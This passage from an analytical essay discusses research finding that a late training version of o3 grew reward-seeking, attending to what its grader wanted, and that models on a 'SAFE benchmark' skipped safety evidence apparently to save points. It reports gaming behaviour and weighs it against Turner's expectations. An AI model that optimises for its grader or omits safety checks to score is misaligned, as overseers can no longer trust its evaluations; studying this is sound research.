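These results support the critics who asked how anyone would instil the right aim. Like the boy who cares about his mother's verdict, the late version of o3 attended closely to what its judge wanted, though nobody had set out to make it do so. The results count only partly against Turner's expectation that developers wouldn't end up with such agents, because the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. Models also sometimes failed to use their new beliefs. The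 versions tested had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

Reward-seeking is also a weaker property than grader-optimisation. An employee who adjusts her work to suit her manager may still care about the work, and the researchers' measure doesn't distinguish between a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that uses it to get something else. As far as the tests show, o3 was trying to satisfy its grader's judgment, not evading a standard of its own. Similarly, the models that skipped safety evidence in the SAFE benchmark seemed mostly to be saving points.
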